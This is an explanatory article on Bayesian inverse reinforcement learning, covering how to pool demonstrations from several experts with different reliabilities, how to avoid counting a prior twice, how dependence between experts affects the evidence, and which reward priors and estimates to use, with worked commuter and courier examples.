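# Combining evidence from several experts in Bayesian inverse reinforcement learning

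## Inferring a reward function from one expert's behaviour

Inverse reinforcement learning is the problem of working out what an agent is trying to achieve from what it does. In ordinary reinforcement learning, a designer writes a reward function, which gives each situation a number for how good it is, and a machine learns behaviour that collects as much reward as possible. For many tasks, nobody knows how to write that function. Millions of people choose a route to work every morning, for example, but there is no ready formula for a good one. The inverse method therefore starts from demonstrations, which are recorded sequences of the situations someone was in and the actions they took, and infers a reward function that would explain the behaviour. Researchers call whoever supplies the demonstrations the expert, whatever their skill.

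Bajgar, Tisnikar and colleagues (2026), in *Q-based Variational Inverse Reinforcement Learning*, credit the computer scientist Stuart Russell with introducing the problem in 1998, and note that control theorists had studied essentially the same problem since Rudolf Kalman's 1964 work. According to Rawat and Rust (2026), in *Dynamic Discrete Choice and Inverse Reinforcement Learning*, the largest published application is in Google Maps, where engineers inferred travellers' route preferences from 110 million trips and improved the quality of recommended routes by 16 to 24%.

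Systems at that scale generally settle on one best guess at the reward function. Bayesian inverse reinforcement learning keeps a probability for every candidate and updates those probabilities as it observes behaviour. It suits combining several experts because Bayes' rule accumulates evidence, but experts can differ in skill and may not want the same things. The methods for several experts modify a method for one.

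### States, actions and Q-values

A commuter stands at a street corner each morning and has to get to the office. She can walk through a park or wait for a bus. Reinforcement learning describes her situation as a Markov decision process. Besides the reward, this consists of states (the corner, the park, the office), actions (walk, bus), transition probabilities that specify how likely each action is to lead from one state to another, and a discount factor that shrinks a reward for every step of delay. "Markov" means that the next state depends only on the present state and action. A policy is a rule for what to do in each state.

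Suppose the office is worth 10, the park 2 and the corner 0, and the discount factor is 0.9. The morning ends at the office. Walking takes her to the park and then, one step later, to the office, so being in the park is worth 2 + 0.9 × 10 = 11. Walking from the corner therefore has a Q-value of 0.9 × 11 = 9.9, where the Q-value of an action is the total discounted reward she can expect if she takes it now and acts optimally afterwards. The bus gets her to the office in a single step with probability 0.8, but with probability 0.2 it drives past and leaves her at the corner to choose again. Its Q-value is 0.9 × (0.8 × 10 + 0.2 × 9.9), about 8.98, so she should walk. If the park were worth 0, the Q-value of walking would fall to 8.1 and that of the bus to about 8.78, and she should wait for the bus.

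### Many rewards for the same behaviour

Now suppose an observer knows the streets and the bus service but not the rewards, and sees her walk every morning. The observer can't tell from this whether she likes the park, or how much. With the other rewards unchanged, any park value above about 0.76 makes walking the better choice. But she would also walk if the park were worth 0 and standing at the corner were worth −5, because she would hate being stranded at the stop. Walking would then have a Q-value of 3.1 and the bus 2.76.

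The two explanations predict different behaviour if the bus service becomes perfectly reliable. The woman who likes the park still walks (9.9 against 9), but the woman who hates the stop takes the bus (4 against 3.1). Rawat and Rust make the general point that reward functions that fit behaviour equally well in one environment can predict different behaviour in another.

Ramachandran and Amir (2007), in *Bayesian Inverse Reinforcement Learning*, illustrate the ambiguity with a process of four states, s0 to s3, and two actions. The expert takes action a1 in every state. In s1, this action keeps the expert in s1 with probability 0.4 and leads to s2 or s3 with probability 0.3 each. All other moves are certain. The policy keeps leading back to s1, so the obvious explanation is that s1 has a high reward. A high reward at s2 with little elsewhere is also a reasonable explanation, since taking a1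 in s1 regularly leads to s2, and the same goes for s3. Watching the expert for longer does not distinguish these explanations, because the policy is the same under all three.

Some solutions are also degenerate. Choi and Kim, in *MAP Inference for Bayesian Inverse Reinforcement Learning*, point out that infinitely many reward functions make any given policy optimal, including constant ones. If every state has the same reward, no action is better than any other, so whatever the expert does is optimal.

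Early algorithms dealt with this by adding a criterion for choosing among the candidate reward functions. Ng and Russell (2000), in *Algorithms for inverse reinforcement learning*, chose the reward function under which the observed policy outperforms other policies by the widest margin. This makes the task a linear programme, which standard software solves quickly. The criterion is a sensible heuristic, but it returns one reward function even when the behaviour supports many, and doesn't show how many there were. Ramachandran and Amir proposed keeping all the candidates and giving each a weight.

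### The Bayesian model

The model needs a prior, which is the probability of each reward function before the learner has seen any behaviour. In the simplest prior, every reward within some range is equally likely. The model also needs a likelihood, which is the probability that the expert would have behaved as observed if a given reward function were true.

For the likelihood Ramachandran and Amir make two assumptions about the expert. The expert is trying to maximise total reward, and so is not trying things out to see what happens. And the expert's policy is stationary: it does not drift over time or depend on what happened in earlier steps. The second assumption lets the learner treat each observed choice as a separate piece of evidence and multiply their probabilities together. What remains is to specify the probability of a single choice. A perfect expert would always take the action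 with the highest Q-value, but real experts slip, and a model that gave every slip a probability of zero would rule out the true reward function at the first mistake. Ramachandran and Amir instead let the probability of an action grow exponentially with its Q-value:

P(a | s, R) = exp(α Q(s, a)) / Σ exp(α Q(s, b))

Here s is the state, a is the action the expert took, and R is the candidate reward function that determines the Q-values. The denominator sums over every action b available in that state, so that the probabilities add up to one. The expert's reliability is α (alpha). Ramachandran and Amir describe it as the learner's confidence in the expert's ability to pick actions of high value. At α = 0 the expert chooses at random, and as α grows, the expert gets closer to always taking the best action. Physicists know the formula as the Boltzmann distribution, and machine-learning researchers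 often call it softmax.

For the commuter, with the corner worth 0 and the office 10, the rule gives these chances of seeing her walk on a given morning:

| Value of the park | Q-value of walking | Q-value of the bus | Chance of walking, α = 0 | Chance of walking, α = 1 | Chance of walking, α = 5 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 8.10 | 8.78 | 50% | 34% | 3% |
| 2 | 9.90 | 8.98 | 50% | 71% | 99% |

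Bayes' rule then turns the prior into a posterior, the learner's belief after seeing the demonstrations D:

P(R | D) = P(D | R) × P(R) / P(D)

Suppose the learner initially considers the two park values equally likely and assumes α = 1. One walk raises the probability that the park is worth 2 from 50% to 68%, and three walks raise it to 91%. A walk followed by a bus ride leaves it at 48%. If the learner instead assumes α = 5, a single walk raises the probability to 97%. If it assumes α = 0, walks don't change the belief, because someone who chooses at random reveals nothing about what she wants. How much a demonstration changes the belief therefore depends on α, which the learner has to supply in this model.

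The denominator in the choice rule matters because it makes a reward function's score depend only on the differences in value between actions. Without it, a reward function could score well by making every action valuable, including those the expert turned down. Ramachandran and Amir abbreviate the denominator to Z and treat it as a constant when proving that their algorithm converges quickly, but the Q-values in its sum change with the candidate reward function. Choi and Kim write the sum out in full, as do later papers.

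Rawat and Rust trace the exponential rule to Daniel McFadden's 1973 work on consumer choice and Rust's 1987 extension of it to sequences of decisions. Economists derive the rule by assuming that the person always takes the best action, but that the observer cannot see some of her reasons, such as a sore foot or a phone call she wants to make on the way. If those hidden reasons follow the bell-like Gumbel distribution, her choices look to the observer exactly like the exponential rule, with Q-values that also allow for the hidden reasons still to come. A low α can therefore mean either that an expert is careless or that the learner's description of the expert's situation leaves a lot out, and the learner cannot tell which from the choice probabilities alone.

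### Computing the posterior

The posterior is easy to calculate by hand for two candidate rewards, but nobody can calculate it exactly when each of a hundred states has its own unknown reward, so Ramachandran and Amir draw samples from it instead. Their algorithm, PolicyWalk, takes a random walk over a grid of possible reward functions. At each step it proposes a neighbouring point and checks whether the policy that was optimal at the old point is still optimal at the new one. If not, it updates the policy, which usually takes only a few rounds of planning. It then accepts or rejects the move with a probability that depends on the posterior at the new point relative to the old one. Over a long run, the walk visits each region in proportion to its posterior probability. The average of the visited points therefore estimates the posterior mean reward, which is the average of all candidates weighted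 by their posterior probabilities.

Planning takes most of the computation. Bajgar, Abate and colleagues (2024), in *Walking the Values in Bayesian Inverse Reinforcement Learning*, timed PolicyWalk on small grid worlds and found that one effectively independent sample took 0.86 seconds with 9 states, 9 seconds with 36, and 246 seconds with 144. Their own sampler proposes Q-values and calculates the rewards from them, which is much easier than calculating Q-values from rewards, and it took 0.77 seconds per effectively independent sample on the largest grid. By 2026 Bajgar and colleagues had replaced sampling with a fitted approximation and were learning from the raw screen images of two Atari games, which no earlier Bayesian method had managed. They still use the exponential choice rule and call it standard.

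### The first experiments

Ramachandran and Amir compared their method with Ng and Russell's on randomly generated decision problems of 10 to 1,000 states, with the true rewards drawn from a Gaussian (bell-curve) distribution. They used two kinds of simulated expert, both deliberately imperfect. One learned its policy by trial and error, but they kept it from converging, so its behaviour was reasonably close to optimal. The other planned a fixed number of steps ahead, slightly fewer than the problem required. The Bayesian learner started from a uniform prior. Ramachandran and Amir measured how far each method's reward function was from the true one, and how much value an agent would lose by following the policy each method recommended.

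The Bayesian method did substantially better on both measures and with both agents, even though the rewards did not come from the uniform prior it assumes and neither agent made mistakes according to its exponential rule. The loss of value is the more informative measure, because reward functions can be far apart and still lead to the same behaviour. In a separate check on a problem with 16 states, the sampled rewards were close to the actual spread of rewards that had produced the same behaviour.

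However, this test compared the method with only one earlier algorithm, on artificial problems with no human experts. The results were less favourable in a later comparison by Choi and Kim, who were proposing a rival way of using the same posterior. On a 24-by-24 grid with 36 unknown reward weights, Ramachandran and Amir's method with a uniform prior lost 1.38 units of value. Maximum entropy lost 0.33 and maximum margin planning lost 10.74, so the Bayesian sampler ranked somewhere in the middle. Choi and Kim give no figures for it on the versions with 576 and 1,024 weights.

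### Where the idea of several experts comes from

In their introduction, Ramachandran and Amir list the advantages of their approach over earlier work. The learner does not need to see a complete optimal policy, the expert can make mistakes, and the prior can include outside knowledge. They add that the learner can "use evidence from multiple experts". Theirs was the first paper on Bayesian inverse reinforcement learning, so the idea of combining experts is as old as the method, but they do not develop it. Their model has a single expert, X, with a single reliability, and they test two simulated agents separately without ever pooling the agents' demonstrations. The open questions at the end concern better priors and what happens when the learner's environment differs from the expert's.

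Ramachandran and Amir write the reliability as α with a subscript X, which suggests that an extension could give each expert a separate α. The notation does not show whether the experts would share a reward function. Eight years later, Ghavamzadeh, Mannor and colleagues (2015) observed in *Bayesian Reinforcement Learning* that most work in the field still assumed a single expert with one fixed reward, although in many applications the learner observes several experts, each pursuing their own reward.

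## Multiplying the evidence when experts share one reward

The simplest assumption about several experts is that they share one reward function and differ only in how reliably they act on it. For example, two couriers at one firm may both want fast deliveries and undamaged parcels, but one knows the city better. Many groups of experts won't fit this assumption, but the case has an exact solution and is the natural starting point for modelling experts whose aims differ.

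### The pooled posterior

Suppose n experts supply demonstrations D1 to Dn. Bayes' rule applies to all of them together:

P(R | D1, …, Dn) = P(R) × P(D1, …, Dn | R) / P(D1, …, Dn)

The awkward term is the joint probability of everyone's behaviour. The learner simplifies it by assuming that, for a given reward function, one expert's choices carry no information about another's. Statisticians call this conditional independence. Two couriers who pursue the same reward will often choose alike, and the assumption allows for that. It only rules out any further resemblance between them. The joint probability then splits into one factor per expert, each with that expert's own reliability:

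P(R | D1, …, Dn) ∝ P(R) × P(D1 | R, α1) × … × P(Dn | R, αn)

The sign ∝ means "proportional to". The learner calculates the right-hand side for every candidate reward function and rescales the results to add up to one, which gives the pooled posterior. It contains the prior once and each expert's likelihood once. The order of the experts makes no difference, so the learner can also take them one at a time, using the posterior after one expert as the prior for the next.

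Experts who share a reward can work in different cities, because the learner calculates each expert's Q-values for that expert's own surroundings. They can also make decisions in different ways. As Bajgar and colleagues point out, a different model of the expert means a different likelihood function, so the learner could use the exponential rule for one courier and a model of short-sighted planning for another.

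*Bayesian multitask inverse reinforcement learning* (Dimitrakakis and Rothkopf, 2011) presents an algorithm that uses a product of this kind. The algorithm draws reward functions and reliabilities from the prior, multiplies together the probabilities of the demonstrations under each draw, and uses the product as that draw's weight in the final average. The model gives each demonstration its own reward function and reliability, and the pooled posterior is the special case in which all the reward functions are the same. Because the algorithm draws the reliabilities too, it also works when they are unknown.

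### Ana and Ben

Ana and Ben are couriers. At one junction they can take the canal path (action a) or the main road (action b). The learner is considering two reward functions, Ra and Rb, which it initially finds equally likely. Under Ra, the canal path has a Q-value of 1 and the main road 0. Under Rb, the values are reversed. Ana has a reliability of 2 and takes the canal path twice. Ben has a reliability of 0.5 and takes the main road five times.

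The calculation is easiest in log-odds, the natural logarithm of the ratio between two probabilities. Log-odds of zero mean that Ra and Rb are equally likely, and positive log-odds favour Ra. Taking logarithms turns the product into a sum:

log-odds after = log-odds before + Ana's evidence + Ben's evidence

An expert's evidence is the logarithm of the probability of their choices under Ra divided by the probability of those choices under Rb. The exponential rule gives Ana an 88% chance of taking the canal path under Ra and 12% under Rb. The ratio is about 7.4, and its logarithm is 2, which is Ana's α. Ben has a 38% chance of taking the main road under Ra and 62% under Rb, so each of his choices contributes −0.5. Each choice therefore counts for or against Ra with a weight equal to that expert's α.

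| | Log-odds if Ana has α = 2 and Ben α = 0.5 | Log-odds if both have α = 1 |
|---|---|---|
| Ana takes the canal path twice | +4 | +2 |
| Ben takes the main road five times | −2.5 | −5 |
| Total | +1.5 | −3 |
| Probability of Ra | 0.82 | 0.05 |
| Probability of Rb | 0.18 | 0.95 |

With the correct reliabilities, Ana's two choices outweigh Ben's five. If the learner assumes that both couriers are equally reliable, it reaches the opposite conclusion, because Ben made more choices. The behaviour is the same in both columns, so the reversal comes entirely from α. An unreliable expert can still outweigh a reliable one by supplying more data, because the product puts no limit on how much one expert can contribute. Eight choices by Ben would cancel Ana's two, and a ninth would shift the conclusion in his favour.

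The weight is exactly α only because the example is symmetric. Suppose instead that the canal path is better by 1 under one reward and by 0.5 under the other. If an expert with α = 1 takes the canal path, the log-odds shift by 0.16 towards the reward with the larger gap. With α = 10, the shift is only 0.007, because the expert would almost certainly take the canal path under either reward. A very reliable expert's choices are therefore strong evidence about which action is better, but weak evidence about how much better it is.

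The rescaling step can also hide a poor fit. The probability of all seven choices is about 0.006 under Ra and 0.001 under Rb, both lower than the 0.008 it would be if the two couriers tossed coins. Ra still gets 0.82 after rescaling because it fits the choices better than Rb, the only alternative. Krasheninnikov, Shah and van Hoof (2021) warn in *Combining reward information from multiple sources* that when sources conflict because the model of one of them is wrong, the rescaled product is likely to be garbage.

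### Counting the prior once

Suppose one analyst watches only Ana and another watches only Ben. Each calculates a posterior and sends it to head office. If head office multiplies the two posteriors, it counts the prior twice, because each posterior already includes it. With n analysts, it counts the prior n times.

The mistake has no effect when the prior odds are even, because multiplying by one changes nothing. Suppose instead that both analysts give Ra a prior probability of 0.1. The prior log-odds are then −2.2, and the correct total is −2.2 + 4 − 2.5 = −0.7, which gives Ra a probability of 0.33. Ana's analyst reports 0.86 and Ben's reports 0.009. Multiplying the odds from the two reports gives Ra a probability of only 0.05.

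The error grows with the number of experts, even if they reveal nothing. Suppose ten analysts each start with a 10% probability for Ra and each watch a courier choosing at random. Each will still report 10%, and the correct pooled answer is also 10%, but multiplying the ten reports gives odds of about 3.5 billion to one against Ra.

To correct this, head office can divide each posterior by its prior, if it knows that prior, to recover the likelihood up to a constant. It can then apply one prior to the product of the likelihoods. *Fusion of Probability Density Functions* (Koliander, El-Laham and colleagues, 2022) explains more generally that the posterior based on everyone's data usually cannot be calculated from the separate posteriors alone. The calculation also requires the likelihoods, the priors and any dependence between the sources. The paper also describes sharing only finished distributions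 as an advantage where privacy matters, because a distribution has no transparent relation to the raw data. A learner that holds all the demonstrations can avoid the problem by never forming separate posteriors.

### The normaliser depends on the reward

Two denominators appear in Bayesian inverse reinforcement learning. The overall probability of the data, P(D1, …, Dn), is the same for every candidate reward function, so it cancels when the learner compares two of them. The denominator of the choice rule, called its normaliser, changes with the reward function, so it generally does not cancel.

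Ramachandran and Amir combine the likelihood's normalizer and the probability of the data into a single constant, so the posterior is proportional to the prior times exp(α E), where E is the sum of the Q-values of the chosen actions. They say the constant is not a problem because their sampler uses just the ratios of posterior probabilities, but only the probability of the data cancels in those ratios.

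The couriers show what can go wrong. Let the discount factor be 0.9 and let the work continue indefinitely. Adding 0.1 to the reward of every state under Rb then raises every Q-value by 0.1/(1 − 0.9) = 1. The canal path now has a Q-value of 1 under Rb and the main road a Q-value of 2. The gap is unchanged, so both couriers would behave exactly as before, and the correct probability of Ra is still 0.82. Without the normaliser, however, the scores are:

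- Ra: 2 × (1 + 1) for Ana and 0.5 × (0 + 0 + 0 + 0 + 0) for Ben, a total of 4
- Rb: 2 × (1 + 1) for Ana and 0.5 × (2 + 2 + 2 + 2 + 2) for Ben, a total of 9

The log-odds become −5, and Rb gets a probability of 0.993. In general, raising all Q-values by c adds c × α to the score for every observed choice, so more experts and more demonstrations make this error worse. In the original example the error was harmless because the two rewards had the same pair of Q-values in opposite order, and so the same normaliser.

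*Reward Learning with Intractable Normalizing Functions* (2023) briefly proves that a learner can ignore the normaliser when it does not depend on the reward. It also shows that the normaliser does depend on the reward in common settings, and that leaving it out causes errors. *Rewriting History with Inverse RL* (2020) illustrates this with an algorithm that must assign each of two recorded trajectories to one of two tasks, one of which has larger rewards. The algorithm assigns both trajectories to the task with larger rewards unless it includes the normaliser, in which case it assigns each to the right task. *Inverse Reward Design* (2017) uses a related model to infer the true reward from a reward function that a designer wrote. The normaliser in that model also prevents a reward function from gaining an advantage by making every trajectory look better.

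When there are few actions, the remedy takes little computation. Dimitrakakis and Rothkopf write the sum out in full, and a learner that already has the Q-values of all the actions only needs to exponentiate and add them. The sum takes a lot of computation when a model assigns probabilities to whole trajectories, because it then runs over every trajectory the expert could have taken.

### Experts with a common teacher

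Suppose ten couriers with α = 1 each take the canal path once. If their choices are independent evidence, the log-odds in favour of Ra are 10 and its probability is 0.99995. But suppose the same instructor trained all ten, and they repeat the route he showed them. The learner has then in effect watched the instructor choose once. If the instructor's reliability is also 1, the log-odds are 1 and the probability is 0.73.

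The shared habit breaks conditional independence because it links the couriers' choices whatever the reward function is. Roadworks that the couriers know about and the learner doesn't would have the same effect. One person's routine can also make choices dependent. If Ben decided on the main road once and has taken it ever since without thinking, his five choices are closer to one independent choice than to five.

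Clemen and Winkler (1985), in *Limits for the Precision and Value of Information from Dependent Sources*, worked out how many independent sources a group of dependent ones is worth. Their formula is simplest when n estimates are equally precise and every pair of errors has the same correlation ρ (rho):

effective number = n / (1 + (n − 1)ρ)

The effective number of independent experts, m, comes from comparing the variances of two averages. If each estimate has an error variance of σ², the average of m independent estimates has a variance of σ²/m. The average of n estimates with correlation ρ has a variance of σ²(1 + (n − 1)ρ)/n, and setting the two equal gives m. Ten experts with a correlation of 0.3 count as about 2.7 independent experts, and a hundred count as about 3.3. The effective number never exceeds 1/ρ, or 3.33 here. Clemen and Winkler describe such upper limits as remarkably low.

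Real correlations can be much higher than 0.3. *Why Are Experts Correlated?* (Broomell and Budescu, 2009) cites a study in which 13 managers and sales staff at *Time* magazine forecast the number of pages the magazine would sell each year, with an average correlation of 0.60 between their forecasts. Other studies it cites found correlations of 0.76 to 0.79 in medicine, 0.82 to 0.96 in economic modelling and 0.84 to 0.97 in sports forecasting. These are correlations between forecasts, but the formula uses the correlation between errors, which is probably lower because good forecasters agree partly by tracking the same facts. If their errors were as correlated as their forecasts, the 13 forecasters would count as 1.6 independent ones, so the true number is probably higher.

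Experts often share training, data and methods. In Broomell and Budescu's model, each expert forms an opinion by weighing the same set of cues and adding random error. If each expert gives every cue equal weight, the correlation between two experts' opinions is 1/(1 + δ), where δ is the variance of the random error divided by the variance of the error-free opinion. At δ = 0.25 the correlation is 0.8, even if the experts have never met.

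This affects which demonstrations are worth collecting. Broomell and Budescu cite Robin Hogarth's 1978 result that adding experts who lower the group's average correlation is more valuable than simply adding the most accurate individuals. A firm that has already recorded ten of the instructor's pupils may therefore learn more from a slightly worse courier who trained elsewhere than from another pupil. *On the Wisdom of Crowds* (2025) reports the same flattening among professional economic forecasters. Averaging more forecasters improves accuracy, but each addition helps much less than the one before, and the shape of the curve depends on how dispersed and dependent their errors are.

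The formula applies to numerical estimates, so it is only a rough guide for demonstrations such as a choice between two routes. The learner must also estimate or assume ρ. Where possible, it is better to model the cause of the dependence directly, for instance by treating the instructor's habit as another unknown.

### Older rules for combining opinions

Statisticians studied how to combine experts long before inverse reinforcement learning existed, but their experts state probabilities. Robert Winkler's *The Consensus of Subjective Probability Distributions* (1968) compared mathematical formulas with feedback and group discussion for reaching a single distribution. Peter Morris's *Combining Expert Judgments* (1977) came close to the pooled posterior. Morris proved that someone who consults a single calibrated expert, meaning one whose stated probabilities can be taken at face value, should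 multiply those probabilities by their own prior and rescale. He also derived a multiplicative rule for several experts. In inverse reinforcement learning, the choice model serves the purpose of calibration, since α determines how much a choice should count.

*Calibration and the Aggregation of Probabilities* criticizes Morris's multiplicative rule for omitting the decision maker's beliefs about the dependence between their own assessment and the expert's. It argues that proper calibration reintroduces the complicated likelihood that Morris had hoped to avoid. Winkler's *Combining Probability Distributions from Dependent Information Sources* (1981) had already modeled dependence, with manageable formulas when the distributions are normal. Genest and Zidek published a taxonomy of solutions and an annotated bibliography in *Combining Probability Distributions* (1986). Koliander and colleagues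 write that there is still no universally accepted method.

Two of the standard rules, linear and logarithmic pooling, average the opinions using weights that add up to one. Linear pooling takes a weighted average of the probabilities. Logarithmic (or geometric) pooling raises each person's probabilities to the power of their weight, multiplies the results and rescales. Multiplicative pooling multiplies the probabilities without averaging them, and can include a fixed factor that corrects for a shared prior. The table applies the three rules to the two analysts at the courier firm, with equal weights and an even prior.

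| Rule | What it does to the reports | Ana's analyst reports 0.98, Ben's 0.08 | Both analysts report 0.90 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Linear pooling | Averages the probabilities | 0.53 | 0.90 |
| Logarithmic pooling | Averages the log-odds | 0.68 | 0.90 |
| Multiplicative pooling | Adds the log-odds | 0.82 | 0.99 |

Dietrich and List (2014), in *Probabilistic Opinion Pooling*, argue that the right rule depends on the information behind the opinions. Suppose both analysts arrive at 0.90. If they watched different couriers, their combined evidence is stronger than either analyst's own, and the pooled probability should be above 0.90. Multiplicative pooling is appropriate here, and with the correction for the prior it gives the pooled posterior. If they watched the same courier, there is no extra evidence, and the pooled probability should stay at 0.90. Dietrich and List recommend logarithmic pooling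 when people have the same information and differ only in how they interpret it.

The main argument for logarithmic pooling is that it is externally Bayesian, meaning that when everyone receives the same new evidence, updating before pooling gives the same result as updating after. Genest used this requirement in *A Characterization Theorem for Externally Bayesian Groups* (1984) to single out the logarithmic rule under certain technical conditions. Suppose both analysts read a customer survey that triples the odds of Ra. Logarithmic pooling gives 0.86 in either order. Linear pooling gives 0.60 if the analysts update first and 0.77 if they pool first. Multiplicative pooling also lacks this property, because updating first counts the survey twice.

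Linear pooling is still the most common rule in practice. *From Proper Scoring Rules to Max-Min Optimal Forecast Aggregation* notes that it is used in meteorology, economics and medical diagnosis, and that it often beats more sophisticated methods, which tend to overfit. Dietrich and List accept it as a fair way to represent a range of opinions, but not as a way to gather the evidence behind them. It also has a Bayesian justification when several rival models analyse the same data and only one is right. The learner can then average their posteriors, weighting each by the probability that its model is correct. The couriers' case is different because every expert's behaviour is evidence about the same reward.

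Many real groups of experts share only some of their information, and the formula for the effective number suggests a rule for combining their evidence. The rule is to raise each expert's likelihood to the power 1/(1 + (n − 1)ρ), multiply the results and apply the prior once, which is exact for equally correlated normal errors. It gives the pooled posterior at ρ = 0, where every power is 1, and logarithmic pooling with equal weights at ρ = 1, where every power is 1/n. With a correlation of 0.3, the instructor's ten pupils would each get a power of 0.27. Their combined log-odds would be 2.7 instead of 10, and the probability of Ra would be 0.94.

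## How the prior enters the combination

The pooled posterior contains the prior only once, but that prior may already include evidence from experts. "Combining experts through the prior" can mean using one expert's posterior as the prior for the next, including advice or earlier findings in the initial prior, or linking the rewards of experts with separate aims.

### Three routes

The learner gets the same pooled posterior if it uses the posterior from Ana's demonstrations as its prior for Ben's, so it can discard demonstrations once it has used them. *Towards Machine Theory of Mind with Large Language Model-Augmented Inverse Planning* (2025) describes the same procedure for a single agent. A language model generates hypotheses about the agent's preferences, assigns them prior probabilities, and updates those probabilities after every action.

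The result matches the pooled posterior only if the learner passes on the whole distribution. *QuickLAP* (Abi Nader, Lee and colleagues, 2025) describes a robot that learns from physical corrections and spoken comments. It carries its best estimate of the reward forward but resets the variance each time, so the tenth correction can move the estimate as far as the first. That suits a robot that has to react to its user within seconds, but the robot never becomes more confident in its estimate. A learner that passes an approximate posterior from expert to expert would also pass on any errors in it. Bajgar and colleagues tested an earlier fast method, AVRIL, on 100 small grid worlds and found its estimates biased towards the prior. Its 90% intervals contained the true reward in only 52% of states.

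Evidence can also come from outside the demonstrations. In a simulated car race, Choi and Kim assumed that the learner knew the driver wanted to reach the finish but not how the driver felt about speed or leaving the track, so they centred the prior for the finish on 1 and all the other priors on 0. Advice from a colleague or the results of an earlier study can enter in the same way, provided that the learner does not use the same evidence again in the likelihood. Suppose the depot manager puts the probability of Ra at 0.98 because she saw Ana take the canal path on the two recorded mornings. If the learner then processes those recordings, it counts that evidence twice. The log-odds become 4 + 4 − 2.5 = 5.5, and the probability of Ra is 0.996 instead of 0.82. The learner can use both the manager's opinion and the recordings of Ana only if the manager based her opinion on other evidence, such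 as customers' complaints.

In models where each expert has their own reward function, a hierarchical prior can also link the experts, so that what the learner infers about one expert's reward changes what it expects of another's.

### Five priors for a reward function

Ramachandran and Amir propose four priors that treat the reward r of each state as an independent draw from one distribution. They justify this independence by the principle of maximum entropy, under which a modeller assumes no structure without information about it.

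- Uniform: P(r) is constant for −Rmax ≤ r ≤ Rmax
- Gaussian: P(r) = exp(−r²/2σ²) / (σ√(2π))
- Laplace: P(r) ∝ exp(−|r|/2σ)
- Beta: P(r) ∝ 1/√((r/Rmax)(1 − r/Rmax)) for 0 < r < Rmax

The uniform prior suits a learner that knows only the range of possible rewards. For a learner that doesn't know the range either, Ramachandran and Amir suggest giving every reward function the same weight, with no limit on the rewards. But under the exponential choice rule, if work continues indefinitely, adding the same amount to every state's reward doesn't change the probability of the expert's choices. The candidates' weights therefore add up to infinity even after the learner has seen the data, so there is no proper posterior.

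The Gaussian and Laplace priors are for problems in which most states have negligible rewards. A single reward of 10 lowers the probability of a reward function as much as a hundred rewards of 1 under the Gaussian prior, but only as much as ten rewards of 1 under the Laplace prior. The Laplace prior is therefore more favourable to reward functions with a few large values and zeros elsewhere.

Ramachandran and Amir intend the Beta prior for planning problems, where a few goal states have high rewards and most states have low or negative ones. Their formula has peaks at both ends of the reward range, but it is symmetric. A state's reward has a 20% chance of falling in the top tenth of the range and the same chance of falling in the bottom tenth, so the prior implies that goal states are as common as ordinary ones on average. A Beta distribution with unequal parameters would fit their description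 better.

The fifth prior drops the assumption that states are independent. It takes its form from the Ising model, which physicists use for magnets whose neighbouring atoms tend to align:

P(R) = (1/Z) exp(−J Σ R(s)R(s′) − H Σ R(s))

The first sum runs over pairs of neighbouring states and the second over all states. J determines how strongly neighbours resemble each other, and H shifts the general level of reward. Because of the minus signs in Ramachandran and Amir's formula, J has to be negative for neighbours to have similar rewards. If rewards are either 1 or −1, with J = −0.5 and H = 0, then two neighbours on their own are 2.7 times as likely to have the same reward as different ones. The learner can then also use an expert's choices in one state to infer something about neighbouring states that no expert has visited.

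Ramachandran and Amir tested this prior on adventure games in which an agent explores a dungeon, collects treasure and avoids guards and traps. A list of yes-or-no features describes each state, such as whether the agent has the key and whether the door is locked. States that differ in one feature are neighbours, and they often have similar rewards. For example, whether the door is locked no longer matters once the agent has picked up the treasure. The researchers generated the games by filling dungeons with objects from a database of common-sense knowledge. The Ising prior recovered the rewards significantly more accurately than the uniform and Gaussian priors did. However, the games had the structure that the prior assumes, and the published comparison reports how close the recovered rewards were to the true ones but not how good the resulting behaviour was.

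Those two measures don't always improve together. When Choi and Kim gave Ramachandran and Amir's method the true Gaussian prior instead of a uniform one, the learned reward weights moved much closer to the true ones in all four grid worlds where they could run it. In one, the distance fell from 3.27 to 0.86. But the value lost by following the learned policy fell in two of the four and rose in the other two.

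The prior matters most where there are no demonstrations. In the grid worlds of Bajgar and colleagues, the experts visited at most 25 of the 64 states. In the other states, the learner had little information besides its Gaussian prior, which allows for negative rewards. Under the resulting posterior, the truly optimal policy had an expected score of only 64, compared with 112 for the policy the learner would choose, because the optimal policy did not avoid states the experts had not visited.

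### The most probable reward

Some methods keep only the reward function with the highest posterior probability, known as the maximum a posteriori or MAP estimate. The logarithm of the posterior is the log-likelihood plus the log-prior plus a constant, so finding this estimate means maximising a score for fit plus a score for plausibility. Many algorithms that never mention Bayes' rule maximise a sum of the same form. Ramachandran and Amir proved that Ng and Russell's algorithm returns the MAP estimate under a Laplace prior when the learner sees the expert's complete, optimal policy. In 2011, Choi and Kim extended the result to five algorithms:

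| Algorithm | How it scores the fit | Implied prior |
|---|---|---|
| Ng and Russell's, for sampled trajectories | How far the expert's behaviour falls short of the best possible value | Uniform |
| Maximum margin planning, without its loss function | The same shortfall, or its square | Gaussian |
| MWAL, a game-theoretic method | The learned policy's advantage over the expert on its weakest feature | Uniform |
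| Policy matching | Squared differences between the expert's action frequencies and the learned policy | Uniform |
| Maximum entropy | Log-probability of the expert's trajectories | Uniform |

The equivalence holds partly by definition, because Choi and Kim allow any of these scores to replace the log-likelihood, whether or not the score corresponds to a realistic model of how experts choose. It is still useful to know when combining experts. For example, a firm that feeds all its couriers' routes into a maximum entropy program has adopted a uniform prior, even if no one intended to.

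A MAP estimate can mislead when the posterior has several peaks. Suppose a learner considers values for the commuter's park in steps of 0.1. The value 8.0 has a probability of 0.10, and the thirty values from 1.0 to 3.9 have a probability of 0.03 each. The MAP estimate is 8.0, although there is a 90% probability that the park is worth less than 4. The posterior mean is 3.0. Ramachandran and Amir expect posteriors in inverse reinforcement learning to usually have several peaks, so they prefer the mean. They also prove that the optimal policy for the mean reward has the lowest expected loss of value under the posterior.

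Choi and Kim argue the opposite, because the posterior mean averages over infinitely many reward functions that conflict with the expert's behavior, and the result can conflict with that behavior too. Their example is a chain of five states with true rewards of 0.1, 0, 0, 0 and 1. One action moves right with probability 0.6 and left with probability 0.4, and the other always returns to the left end. The expert always tries to move right, which is optimal. The learner knows the three middle rewards and must estimate the two at the ends. The MAP estimate leads to the expert's policy, but the posterior mean leads to a policy that stays at the left end once it is there.

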